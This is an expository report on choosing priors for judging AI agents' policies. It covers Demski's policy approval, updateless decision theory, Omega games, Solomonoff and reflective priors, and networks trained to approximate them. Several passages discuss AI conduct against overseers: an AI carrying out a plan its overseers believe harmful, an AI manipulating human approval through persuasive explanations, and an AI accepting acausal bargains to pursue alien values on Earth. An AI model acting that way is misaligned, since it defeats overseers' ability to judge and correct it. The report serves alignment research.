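# Pretrained models as practical stand-ins for universal or reflective priors

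## What does it mean to approve an agent's policy from a prior?

Judging in advance whether an AI agent's behaviour is acceptable requires some set of beliefs about the world, and different beliefs can give different judgements. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, require the agent's behaviour to look good according to a single probability distribution, fixed before the agent observes anything. Theorists have described ideal distributions for this purpose, but nobody can run them. A pretrained model, a neural network trained to predict a very large body of text or other data, also yields a probability distribution, and people run such models every day. Whether one could stand in for the ideal depends first on what the distribution would be used for.

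A *prior* is a probability distribution that someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Updating on the evidence turns it into a *posterior*. The usual updating rule is conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines this as the rule that a person who becomes certain of a proposition should move to their old degrees of belief conditional on that proposition. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to everything an agent might observe. The *overseer* is the person, group or system whose judgement decides which policies the agent may follow.

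Suppose a grower leaves a greenhouse to an automatic heater, and frost comes one night in ten. The thermometer gives a low reading on 90% of frosty nights and 10% of other nights, so a low reading raises the probability of frost from a prior of 10% to a posterior of 50%. Heating costs $20 a night, and frost in an unheated greenhouse does $100 of damage. The grower could wait for a low reading and then compare the $20 cost of heating with an expected loss of $50. Or she could compare whole policies in the afternoon, using only the prior. Never heating costs an average of $10 a night, always heating costs $20, and heating only after low readings costs $4.60. Both methods lead her to choose a heater that comes on when the reading is low.

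Comparing whole policies by the prior is *updateless* choice. Wei Dai, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, built a decision theory on it, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions is best by its prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure out. Before receiving any input, the agent goes through every possible mapping f and computes

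EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways events might go, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It keeps the mapping with the highest total, f\*, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X). Such an agent still responds to what it sees, as the heater responds to the thermometer. It just never uses what it sees to revise the beliefs by which it ranked the mappings.

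### Demski's rule

Wei Dai's agent judges itself by its own prior. In Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018), the human whom the agent is supposed to help does the judging. Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first called the idea policy approval, but changed the name because it sounded too much like "approval-directed agent", a different design. This report uses the older name from here on because it describes the idea better.

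The set-up has a robot and a perfectly rational human. The human has a probability function P_H over complete states of the world, and a utility function U_H that scores how good each state is. The robot is in an epistemic state e, which covers whatever it has observed and worked out, and it can take any of the actions a₁ to aₙ. Write R(e) = aᵢ for the proposition that the robot takes action aᵢ when in state e. What the human would like the robot to do is then

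R(e) = the aᵢ that maximises Σ P_H(s | R(e) = aᵢ) · U_H(s), summing over all states s.

To apply the rule, the human supposes for each action that the robot is the kind of robot that takes that action in state e. She works out how probable each state of the world would then be, weights the utilities accordingly, and compares the totals. She conditions on how the robot would behave in e. She does not condition on e having come about, and that is what makes the rule updateless. (It handles one epistemic state at a time, where McAllister's version ranks entire mappings; Demski sets the difference aside.)

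The usual alternative is value learning, in which the robot works out what the human wants and then pursues it using its own beliefs. The formula keeps U_H but replaces P_H with the robot's own probability function, P_R. A robot under policy approval also needs P_R, because it can't observe P_H and U_H directly and has to estimate them from evidence. But it uses P_R only to estimate how the human would judge a policy. Demski argues that policy approval can go wrong only if the robot is wrong about the human, whereas a value learner can understand the human's wishes perfectly and still do something she would strongly oppose.

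### Choices do not reveal beliefs

Demski argues for keeping the human's beliefs, even though the robot's are probably better, partly because nobody can infer a person's utilities from her choices without also settling her probabilities. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, had shown that human behaviour is consistent with any values if one assumes the right kind of irrationality. Demski points out that choices remain ambiguous even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, someone may appear to ignore all evidence that love isn't real because she gives that possibility a tiny probability or because she doesn't care what happens in a loveless universe, and her choices would be the same in either case.

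Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009) gives the algebra. It defines q as the probability p of each outcome multiplied by its utility u. The expected utility of an action is the sum of q over the outcomes compatible with it, divided by the sum of p over those outcomes. Mixing some of q into p changes both the probabilities and the utilities, but within limits the ranking of actions does not change. Demski calls this Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who found it earlier.

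In Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*, a traveller can take a left or a right path and thinks two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left path to a swamp. The table puts the traveller's probabilities and utilities beside a second set. Each new probability is the old one plus half of q, and each new utility is q divided by the new probability.

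| World and path | Probability, first set | Utility, first set | Probability, second set | Utility, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | +1 | 0.375 | +0.67 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.3125 | +0.4 |

With the first set, going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. With the second set, left has 0.22 and right has −0.29. Both travellers go left, and they would agree about every other choice among these outcomes. But the first thinks Left World is 50% likely whichever way she goes, while the second thinks it is 67% likely if she goes left and 29% likely if she goes right.

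This becomes a problem only when a robot combines the traveller's utilities with its own beliefs. Suppose the robot gives Left World a probability of 30%, whichever path it takes. With the first set of utilities, it goes right, because the expected utility is 0.05 for right and −0.05 for left. With the second, it goes left, because the expected utility is −0.27 for left and −0.32 for right. The robot can't tell from the traveller's choices which utilities are hers. Under Demski's rule it doesn't need to, because it uses her probabilities and utilities as a pair, and every pair that fits her choices gives the same answer.

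How far this argument reaches depends on what one assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that, under Bolker's theorem, two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Leonard Savage's theorem yields a unique function, but only with an axiom that an outcome's desirability never depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Demski regards axioms of that kind as cheating. The philosopher James Joyce suggests adding assumptions about a person's beliefs that don't come from her choices. So the result is about choices alone, and a robot that could ask people what they believe might get further.

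### Counterfactual mugging

In the greenhouse, it didn't matter whether the grower judged from the prior or the posterior, but it does matter in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. The player had no warning of the game, and Omega will never come back. The coin has landed tails, and the player must decide whether to pay.

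Let p be the probability of the branch in which Omega pays out, according to whichever beliefs do the judging. The policy of paying when asked is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. At p = 1/2 paying is worth $4,950. An overseer who judges by this sum approves of paying whenever p exceeds 1/101, just under 1%. Once the player has seen tails and updated, p is zero and paying is a plain loss of $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory (which counts only what an action brings about) and evidential decision theory (which also counts what the action is evidence for) both refuse, and updateless decision theory pays.

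A human and a machine can easily share a prior over a coin flip. Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega asks for the $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even, and would have paid the $10,000 had it been odd. The digit is 8, but a human who has never looked it up gives odd and even a probability of about one half each, so under her prior the policy of paying is still worth about $4,950.

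The policy's value changes if the judge already knows the digit. Demski imagines an AI that starts with the first million digits of pi in its prior, and a human who knows no more than a hundred. By the AI's prior, p is zero and the same policy is worth −$100, so the AI refuses to pay, even though it is updateless and wants exactly what the human wants. It would have paid if it had learned the digit later, as an observation. The human, judging by her own prior, wishes it would pay. If Omega approached the human instead, the AI might try to keep her from playing.

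Not everyone finds the human's wish reasonable. Rohin Shah (2018) disagreed with Demski's post in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, though he said he had most likely misunderstood it. In the discussion under the post, he asked why an AI that knows the digit shouldn't save him from losing money. Demski conceded that the example won't persuade anyone who would refuse to pay in the original game, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the contents, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take everything. The AI's known theorems happen to include a short proof of what Omega does. A value learner with that proof in its prior treats the contents as settled, takes everything and gets $10. A human who lacks the proof still believes that the contents vary with the AI's choice, and so expects $500 from taking half and $10 from taking everything.

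Another commenter thought the example was self-defeating, since a proof of what Omega does would also settle what the AI does and leave it nothing to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise that the proof bears on its own action, for instance if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could then know the prediction without knowing what it was about to do, and its probabilities could no longer link the two. That seems right, though it makes the example depend on the AI being ignorant in this particular way.

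### Two priors and one plan

Omega is an odd basis for a design, but Demski also gives an example without a predictor. After all the evidence so far, an AI thinks a plan will very likely do a great deal of good, while its human overseers think it will very likely do harm. The AI has to decide before anyone has time to test the rival hypotheses. A value learner carries out the plan because, by its own probabilities, the plan is good for human values. An AI under policy approval holds back, and Demski thinks it is right to.

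Demski admits that a sensible value learner might never let this situation arise, since it would know that people want a say in big decisions about their future. The humans may also be wrong about the plan, in which case holding back loses all the good it would have done. Shah said he would be satisfied with an AI that had the true utility function and magically correct beliefs, whether or not it could justify itself to anyone, but he didn't think people could build one. Demski thinks such an AI would give humans no reason to trust it, and they might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. He wants an AI that humans have good grounds to trust.

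One commenter on the post, choosing as an engineer who had to build something now, preferred a mixture of approaches. The AI would pursue human values according to its own beliefs and ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from what policy approval would recommend, though this only helps when there is time to ask.

### Lottery tickets and bad beliefs

Shah's sharpest example was an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. He argued that it should buy the ticket even though its owner, who doesn't know what it knows, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If she considers them well calibrated, so that what the AI believes with 90% confidence turns out true about nine times in ten, she will approve of the policy of buying in such cases, and the AI will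 buy the ticket. If she considers them unreliable, she has no reason to want the ticket, and Demski sees no point in building an AI to act on conclusions its owner has good reason to distrust.

The objection is much weaker when the possible gain far exceeds the possible loss. If the ticket costs $1 and the prize is $1 million, the owner should approve the policy as soon as she thinks the AI's numbers have better than a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The objection is more serious when a mistake would lose about as much as a success would gain, because she then has to think the AI's numbers are more likely right than wrong, and she may wrongly doubt them.

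Shah also asked how an AI under policy approval could ever do better than the people it serves, since its better estimates of what will happen no longer count. If the AI first explains its plan and the human then approves, her beliefs have changed, and the AI is aligned with something it can manipulate. Demski replied to the first worry that the AI can search through far more plans than a human could, scoring them by her beliefs. It can also use any algorithm whose beliefs she trusts more than her own, because she would prefer that it did. A commenter doubted even this, asking why the AI would give its particular answer when that string of words has no special value by the human's present beliefs. Demski promised a proof. The formula already contains part of a reply, since the state e includes the calculation that produced the string, and a human who trusts the calculation will want to hear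 its result. But she has to understand e well enough to see that, and Demski concedes that e may be a large stream of data with parts no human could make sense of.

The worry about manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a fixed prior protects against it only partly. The human scores the policy of giving a persuasive speech using the beliefs they held before hearing it. But a human who wrongly expects the AI's explanations to be honest would approve of that policy from the start.

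Wei Dai wrote that he was so unsure what his own probabilities ought to be that there might be nothing in them he would want an AI to learn and use uncritically. He thought the prior an AI should use depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, the AI should use its greater intellect to find the correct prior. If they express how much a person cares about each possible world, perhaps the AI should use that person's prior.

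Demski had two replies. The first is that someone who knows he is confused about probability expects good philosophical arguments to change his mind. A policy chosen using his present beliefs will therefore have the AI behave differently if such arguments turn up, and may have it spend considerable effort looking for them. This extends the post's point about the low quality of human beliefs in general, which is that an updateless agent mostly acts as if it had learned from what it sees. The second reply concedes that Demski accepted policy approval only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely", and that he did not know whether any reasoner's beliefs at a given moment deserve to be locked in for good. The post also acknowledges that real people probably have no coherent P_H, so the AI would have to decide which parts of a person's beliefs to keep and which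 to treat as mistakes. Policy approval therefore does not avoid the difficulty that value learning has with human values.

### Whose prior?

The verdict therefore depends on a probability that somebody has to supply. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a LessWrong contributor writing as MBlume asks where the one half in Nesov's calculation comes from. MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn, red or blue, and makes the stakes equal, at 1,000 units of utility either way. The player has investigated the marble's colour for years and changed her mind several times. Unknown to her, a prediction market has also been tracking the question. In Nesov's game, the overseer approves of paying unless almost certain that the payout branch is impossible. With equal stakes, the threshold probability for that branch rises to one half, so even a slight lean in the prior decides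 whether the overseer approves. This leaves open which of the player's changing opinions, or the market's, should go into the calculation.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes a drawback of fixing an answer permanently. If an AI bets on digits of pi as it would on coins, consistency seems to require a permanent prior over mathematical facts. The AI then keeps paying Omega even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

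A prior that already includes the digit, or the proof about Omega, leads to the wrong verdict by the human's standards. The natural remedy is to remove that knowledge, and Demski thinks removing enough can solve more or less any decision problem. But an agent whose prior contains too little knowledge no longer understands what its policies would lead to, and a prior as broad as the universal one has other problems. Demski settled on the human's prior because it seemed to lie between those extremes, though he knew that it is often mistaken and that nobody has written it down. The verdict on a policy depends heavily on the prior, and this leaves open which prior an overseer should use.

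## What are universal and reflective priors, and why can neither be used as it stands?

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on anyone's opinions could look for a prior that contains none. The best-known attempt comes from Ray Solomonoff. In the 1960s, he proposed predicting data by considering every program that might have produced them and giving more weight to shorter programs.

Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and write its program by tossing a fair coin, heads for 1 and tails for 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines the Solomonoff prior as the distribution of what the machine then outputs. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so the prior probability of a string x is

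M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

summing over every program p whose output begins with x. If only two programs did that, one of 3 bits and one of 5, M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32, or about 16%. Programs can also use later coin tosses as a source of randomness, so the hypotheses include processes that involve chance. Solomonoff induction updates this prior on the data. After the string x, it gives the next bit b a probability of M(xb)/M(x).

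### Dominance and the error bound

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the prior as a weighted average of hypotheses, which comes to the same thing up to a constant factor:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x).

Each ν is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to strings, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Therefore ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) for every hypothesis ν and every string x. Theorists call this property dominance.

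Dominance limits how badly ξ can predict. A predictor's *log-loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Its *regret* is its extra log-loss compared with another predictor. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives ξ a regret of at most K(ν) bits compared with ν, however long the data run.

A toy mixture illustrates the bound. It gives weight 1/8 to the hypothesis that every bit is a 1 and weight 7/8 to the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses. Suppose the data are all 1s.

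| 1s seen so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Total log-loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 61% | 0.83 bits |
| 3 | 77% | 2.09 bits |
| 10 | 99.7% | 2.99 bits |

The total never passes 3 bits, because the correct hypothesis began with a weight of 2^−3. In the same way, Solomonoff induction's total is at most 1,000 bits on any sequence that a 1,000-bit program can generate. Each prediction that gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to the total, so there can be at most 1,000 such predictions, even in an endless sequence.

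The bound holds even if the world isn't computable because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, it compares the prior with every computable predictor, whatever process produces the data. But if that process isn't among the hypotheses, the bound may be the only guarantee. The posterior can oscillate forever, and events given a probability of 90% need not happen 90% of the time.

### Why nobody can compute it

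Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually output x, but no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without producing anything ever will. Running more programs for longer gives a lower bound that rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. The prediction for the next bit is a ratio of two values of M, so its approximations can rise or fall before they settle.

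No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence, however clever its design. Given any computable predictor, a short program can run it, check at each step which bit it rates more likely, and output the other one. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of its bits a probability of at most one half, so it never learns the sequence.

Adding an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, does not help either. As Kusum explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a strong enough oracle makes the old predictor's probabilities computable. But the hypotheses can now use the oracle too, and the best predictor for this larger class cannot be computed even with the oracle.

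An overseer might tolerate this, since she could stop every program after a fixed time and use whatever it had output by then. The resulting prior would be cruder. A different problem would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### The choice of programming language

A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so the weights depend on the choice of reference universal machine. The usual defence is that this choice matters little given enough data, because any universal machine can imitate any other. If a program of c bits makes machine A behave like machine B, no hypothesis needs more than c extra bits on A. Choosing A over B can therefore add at most about c bits to a predictor's total log-loss. If c is 1,000, that averages 0.0001 bits per observation over ten million observations.

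This defence covers predictions that someone makes after updating. An updateless judge scores a policy f by

Σ w(h) · V(f, h),

where w(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h and V(f, h) is how well the policy does if h is true. The data do nothing to w(h).

Often this makes no difference. In the greenhouse, what happens on a night with a low reading depends only on what the heater does at low readings, so the judge can choose the best response to each reading separately. Hypotheses that made that reading unlikely have little effect on her choice. With enough data, the language stops mattering to her as well, except when the payoff in one world depends on what the policy would do in another, as in Omega's game.

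Suppose the prior contains one program for the world where Omega's coin lands heads and one for the world where it lands tails. In one language the programs are equally long, so heads has a probability of one half and the policy of paying is worth $4,950. In another language the heads program is seven bits longer, so heads has a probability of 1/129, which is below the threshold of 1/101, and paying is worth about −$22. The agent has seen tails in both cases, and no later observation will change which policy it prefers. For a predictor, the same difference could add at most seven bits to its total loss. Only a very odd language would treat the two sides of a coin so unequally, but seven bits is a tiny difference between worlds with different physical laws or inhabitants.

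Even an agent that updates can still be misled by a bad prior, because it gets no data about actions it never tries. It may believe that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic, and so never test that belief. Building on this idea, Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They prove that for some computable environment and some reference machine, such an agent never settles into the behaviour that is best according to its own beliefs, even though its prior includes the true environment.

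Requiring the reference machine to be simple doesn't settle which machine to use, because measuring a machine's simplicity requires a description language, and one must also choose that language.

### What a broad prior does to an updateless agent

A prior that covers every computable world includes some very strange ones. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) describes an agent whose prior gives even odds to ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. On Earth, Omega offers its usual game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 there, but it forfeits the lizards' reward. If that reward exceeds $4,950, the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

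Even if Lizard World had a weight of only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough, and a universal prior includes worlds with far larger rewards. Capping the agent's utility would limit the damage. Other worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel this effect, but whether they do depends on their weights, which depend on the reference machine.

Demski thinks this undermines the usual case for updateless decision theory. The theory is supposed to handle problems like Omega's, but a realistic agent has to learn which problem it is facing. It needs a broad prior to learn this, and a broad prior will probably contain something that stops the agent from acting on what it has learned.

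Demski imagines a Bayesian who objects that an updateless agent gives up the best action on Earth only for a good reason, because it expects to gain more elsewhere. He answers that "Prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". The Bayesian's argument works only for someone who trusts the prior, and an overseer has little reason to trust one that gives weight to the lizards' world merely because that world has a short program.

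One remedy is to limit how much the prior lets one world's payoffs depend on behaviour in another. The Bayesian replies that this is advice to be deluded unless reality has the same limits, and Demski concedes for the sake of argument that it doesn't. He also considers letting the hypotheses bargain over the policy, so that those making excessive demands get less influence, but he only roughly sketches how this would work. A third option is to revise the prior over time, which gives up some updatelessness.

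*Policy Alignment* describes a more far-reaching version of the same problem. The Solomonoff prior may include a world that has more weight than ours and is inhabited by Omegas. They offer to pursue human values in their universe if the AI pursues alien values in most universes, including Earth's. If their world's program is 20 bits shorter than ours, their world has about a million times the weight. An AI using that prior would accept the bargain even if the benefit to human values there were only slightly more than a millionth of the harm to them here.

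Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is likely, but he finds it plausible that some weird universes outweigh ours in the Solomonoff prior and might offer a similar one. Agents in those universes might also try to influence the prior's predictions. Under policy approval, the AI would decline the bargain unless the humans approved of it. So human beliefs, despite their faults, improve on the universal prior in one way, by giving such universes little weight.

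### Priors that contain the reasoner

People use the word "reflective" for two different properties of a prior. In the mathematical literature, a reflective prior is one whose hypotheses can include the reasoner itself and others like it. People also use the word for a prior they would accept on reflection, though "endorsed prior" is a better name for that. A prior could easily have either property without the other.

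Solomonoff's prior isn't reflective in the mathematical sense. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Marcus Hutter, plans using Solomonoff's prior and is even harder to compute than the prior, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. *Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong.

A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the process producing the data. A Bayesian with such a prior makes predictions that converge on the correct ones. Game theorists want players who learn about each other to have priors like this, but that is hard to arrange. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies the other might be using, and works out the best reply. If the first player's best reply isn't on the second player's list, we can add it. But the longer list changes the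 second player's beliefs, and so perhaps her best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding it there may change the first player's best reply, and so on. A solution requires lists that already contain the best replies of players who use those lists.

*Reflective oracles* provide one. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, whereas an ordinary oracle answers questions about machines weaker than itself. Each query is whether a machine T outputs 1 after a history σ with a probability greater than a threshold p. Kusum's exact condition is that for each T and σ there must be a number q that is at least the probability that T outputs 1, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above it. If p equals q, it may answer at random.

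The oracle needs randomness to handle machines that contradict its answers. Meulemans and colleagues describe a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no, so either fixed answer is wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes or no with equal probability, so that the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time.

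*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines a universal prior over all environments that machines with a reflective oracle can compute, including environments that contain other agents using such a prior. The best predictor for this class belongs to the class itself, which is not true of Solomonoff's construction with computable hypotheses.

Kusum shows that the reflective version also does better with rules that cover only part of the data. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. They chose the odd bits by looking at the Solomonoff prior's predictions, and the probability it gives the copied bit keeps falling short of certainty by a fixed margin. A rescaled version of the prior does learn the rule. Kusum's reflective predictor learns all such computable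 partial rules, including those that only put limits on a probability. That would suit an overseer who understands some regularities in the world and has no model of the rest.

The reflective prior still can't be used in practice. Theorists have proved that some reflective oracles can be approximated in the limit, but not that anyone could tell when an approximation was good enough. *Embedded Agency* adds that agents built on these oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

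### The Reflective Universal Inductor

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose an alternative called the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, or RUI. Its oracle answers questions about a single predictor, of the form "is the probability of bit b after history h greater than p?" The predictor is

ρ = Σ 2^−K(M) · λ_M,

where the sum runs over machines M that can consult the oracle, and λ_M is the distribution of M's output. This is circular. The oracle's answers depend on ρ, which is an average over machines, and what those machines do depends on the oracle's answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent combination exists.

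They don't know whether there is only one. If there are several, an updateless overseer would have to choose one as well as a reference machine, and data might not settle that choice for her either.

When a machine runs forever without output, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The RUI avoids this by leaving that probability out. However, all agents using the same RUI must share one prior, and their machines may make only a limited number of queries for each bit of output, which rules out exact planning over an unlimited future.

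Priors of this kind favour worlds in which the agent resembles other things in its environment. Suppose the agent's program and its environment, which contains another agent, each take 40 bits to describe, or 80 bits in total when described separately. If both agents use the same 30-bit routine, a program for the whole world can include it once and needs only about 50 bits. The prior then gives that world 2^30 (roughly a billion) times the weight it would have if the two descriptions were independent. This arithmetic is approximate, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior links agents to their environments in this way for any reference machine, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

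The link affects how an overseer judges policies. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting if the other's choice is held fixed. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate. Demski's rule conditions on what the robot does in a given state, so an overseer with a prior like this would also count the behaviour of similar systems elsewhere when judging a policy. Demski allows for a human who prefers to count only what the robot causes, and that human might reach a different verdict from the same prior.

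Meulemans and colleagues see foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI systems, as a practical counterpart to the RUI. Like the RUI, many of these models predict both what an agent will observe and what it will do. A network trained on data from agents that predict one another can return a prediction without simulating an endless chain of agents. The RUI's predictions about worlds that contain it are consistent by definition, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee the same for a network. Meulemans and colleagues accept that a network's predictions will be imperfect, and suggest that having it reason step by step might bring them closer to the ideal.

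They also note that the two learn differently. Their ideal agent starts with a prior over all computable worlds and updates exactly on one unbroken history. A foundation model adjusts its weights on batches of separate examples, then adapts further to the input it is given. They consider it an open problem whether training can make a network robustly approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simplicity.

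### The prior an overseer would endorse

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks an imaginary Bayesian to suppose that people have found the correct human utility function, can build a working updateless agent, and only have to choose its prior. The Bayesian would use exactly our own prior. He rejects the Solomonoff prior because the agent would sacrifice human interests to worlds that nobody believes in. He also rejects a prior with too much knowledge built in, because the agent would then refuse bargains that people would want it to accept.

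Nobody knows what that is, so the Bayesian suggests that the AI could estimate it. Demski asks whether the AI should be updateless about the estimate. Suppose there are two candidates, and one is so bad that even a 50/50 mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other. The Bayesian agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is right and drop the other. Demski then argues that people, like this AI, are still working out which prior to use, and that they are less uncertain about what they believe now than about which beliefs they would endorse.

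One Bayesian objection is that a reasoner has to trust its own prior, since by its own calculations no other beliefs would serve it better. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the reasoner can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. With any stand-in, likewise, an overseer could have good reason to prefer a network's probabilities to her own without having inspected them all, though she would still need grounds for thinking they were more accurate.

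### Logical inductors

Besides containing too little information about Earth, universal and reflective priors assume too much mathematical knowledge. A reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs already knows the digit of pi in Omega's game, so it refuses to pay, as does Demski's AI, which knows a million digits of pi.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed *logical inductors* to represent uncertainty about mathematics. These are computable procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. Classical Bayesians require that no series of bets against their probabilities guarantees them a loss, which is possible only if they know every logical consequence. Logical induction weakens this requirement by considering only betting strategies that are quick to compute.

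An overseer could stop the procedure at some stage and judge policies by the probabilities it had reached, but she would have to decide when to stop. Probabilities from a late stage would already reflect the digit's value, while those from an early stage may be too uninformed to predict what a policy would lead to. The guarantees don't help her choose, because they concern the long run. Under one that Kusum mentions, the average error repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to zero, but the guarantee doesn't specify when. Demski doubts whether any reasoner's beliefs at a given moment deserve to be fixed permanently, and this doubt applies fully to a logical inductor stopped partway.

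### What a stand-in would have to preserve

A practical substitute should keep the universal prior's breadth by giving some weight to every pattern that might be real, and enough weight to simple patterns that they can be learned from little data. There is no reason to reproduce the prior's exact weights, which come from an arbitrary choice of machine. Reflective oracles and the RUI add the requirement that predictions stay consistent when the world contains the predictor and others like it, which matters more as copies of one AI system spread.

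An endorsed prior must also give rival worlds weights that the overseer would endorse, which is hard to do if the prior is broad. A prior broad enough to learn anything will give Lizard World some weight, and narrowing it to exclude Lizard World may exclude the truth as well. Program length is a poor guide to which worlds to exclude. A pretrained model's weights on rival worlds come mainly from what people have written, which might be a better guide, and ordinary computers can run the model.

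## Can a neural network be trained to predict like Solomonoff induction?

Nobody can compute the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior, but it is easy to sample from something close to it. Researchers can write a program by tossing a coin, run it for a while, and keep its output. They can do this millions of times and train a neural network to predict the outputs, in the hope that it will approximate Solomonoff induction while running on ordinary hardware. This hope is based on a general result about networks trained on many sources at once.

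### From samples to a Bayesian mixture

In *meta-training*, one network learns to predict sequences from many sources. For each sequence, the trainer picks a source at random, has it generate some symbols, and adjusts the network to reduce its log-loss on each next symbol. The network's input contains the symbols but no label for the source.

Suppose the sources are two biased coins, one of which lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. For each training sequence, the trainer picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. Of 1,000 sequences, about 500 come from each coin. The 80% coin lands heads first in 400 of its sequences, and heads again in 320 of those. The 20% coin lands heads first in 100 of its sequences, and heads again in 20 of those. So 500 sequences begin with heads, and 340 of them, or 68%, continue with heads.

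After seeing heads, the network therefore gets the lowest average log-loss by giving a second head a probability of 68%. Its average loss is then 0.904 bits per prediction, compared with 0.962 bits for a forecast of 80% and 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. One head raises the probability of the 80% coin from 50% to 80%, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Bayes' rule also gives the forecast with the lowest average log-loss after longer sequences.

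| Tosses so far | Probability of the 80% coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 80% | 68% |
| Heads, heads | 94% | 76% |
| Heads, heads, heads | 98% | 79% |
| Heads, tails | 50% | 50% |

Training sequences that begin with heads come from the two coins in the proportions Bayes' rule gives. The network can therefore learn the Bayesian prediction by matching how often heads comes next in those sequences, without having Bayes' rule programmed into it.

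Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Let P(θ) be the probability that the trainer picks source θ, and P(τ | θ) the probability that this source generates the sequence τ. The average log-loss of a predictor π is then

−Σ P(τ) · log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ P(θ) · P(τ | θ).

The left-hand sum runs over sequences and the right-hand sum over sources. The loss is lowest when π equals P, the Bayesian mixture of all the sources. Each source's prior weight in this mixture is how often the trainer picks it. In principle, an overseer could therefore choose a network's prior by choosing its training data.

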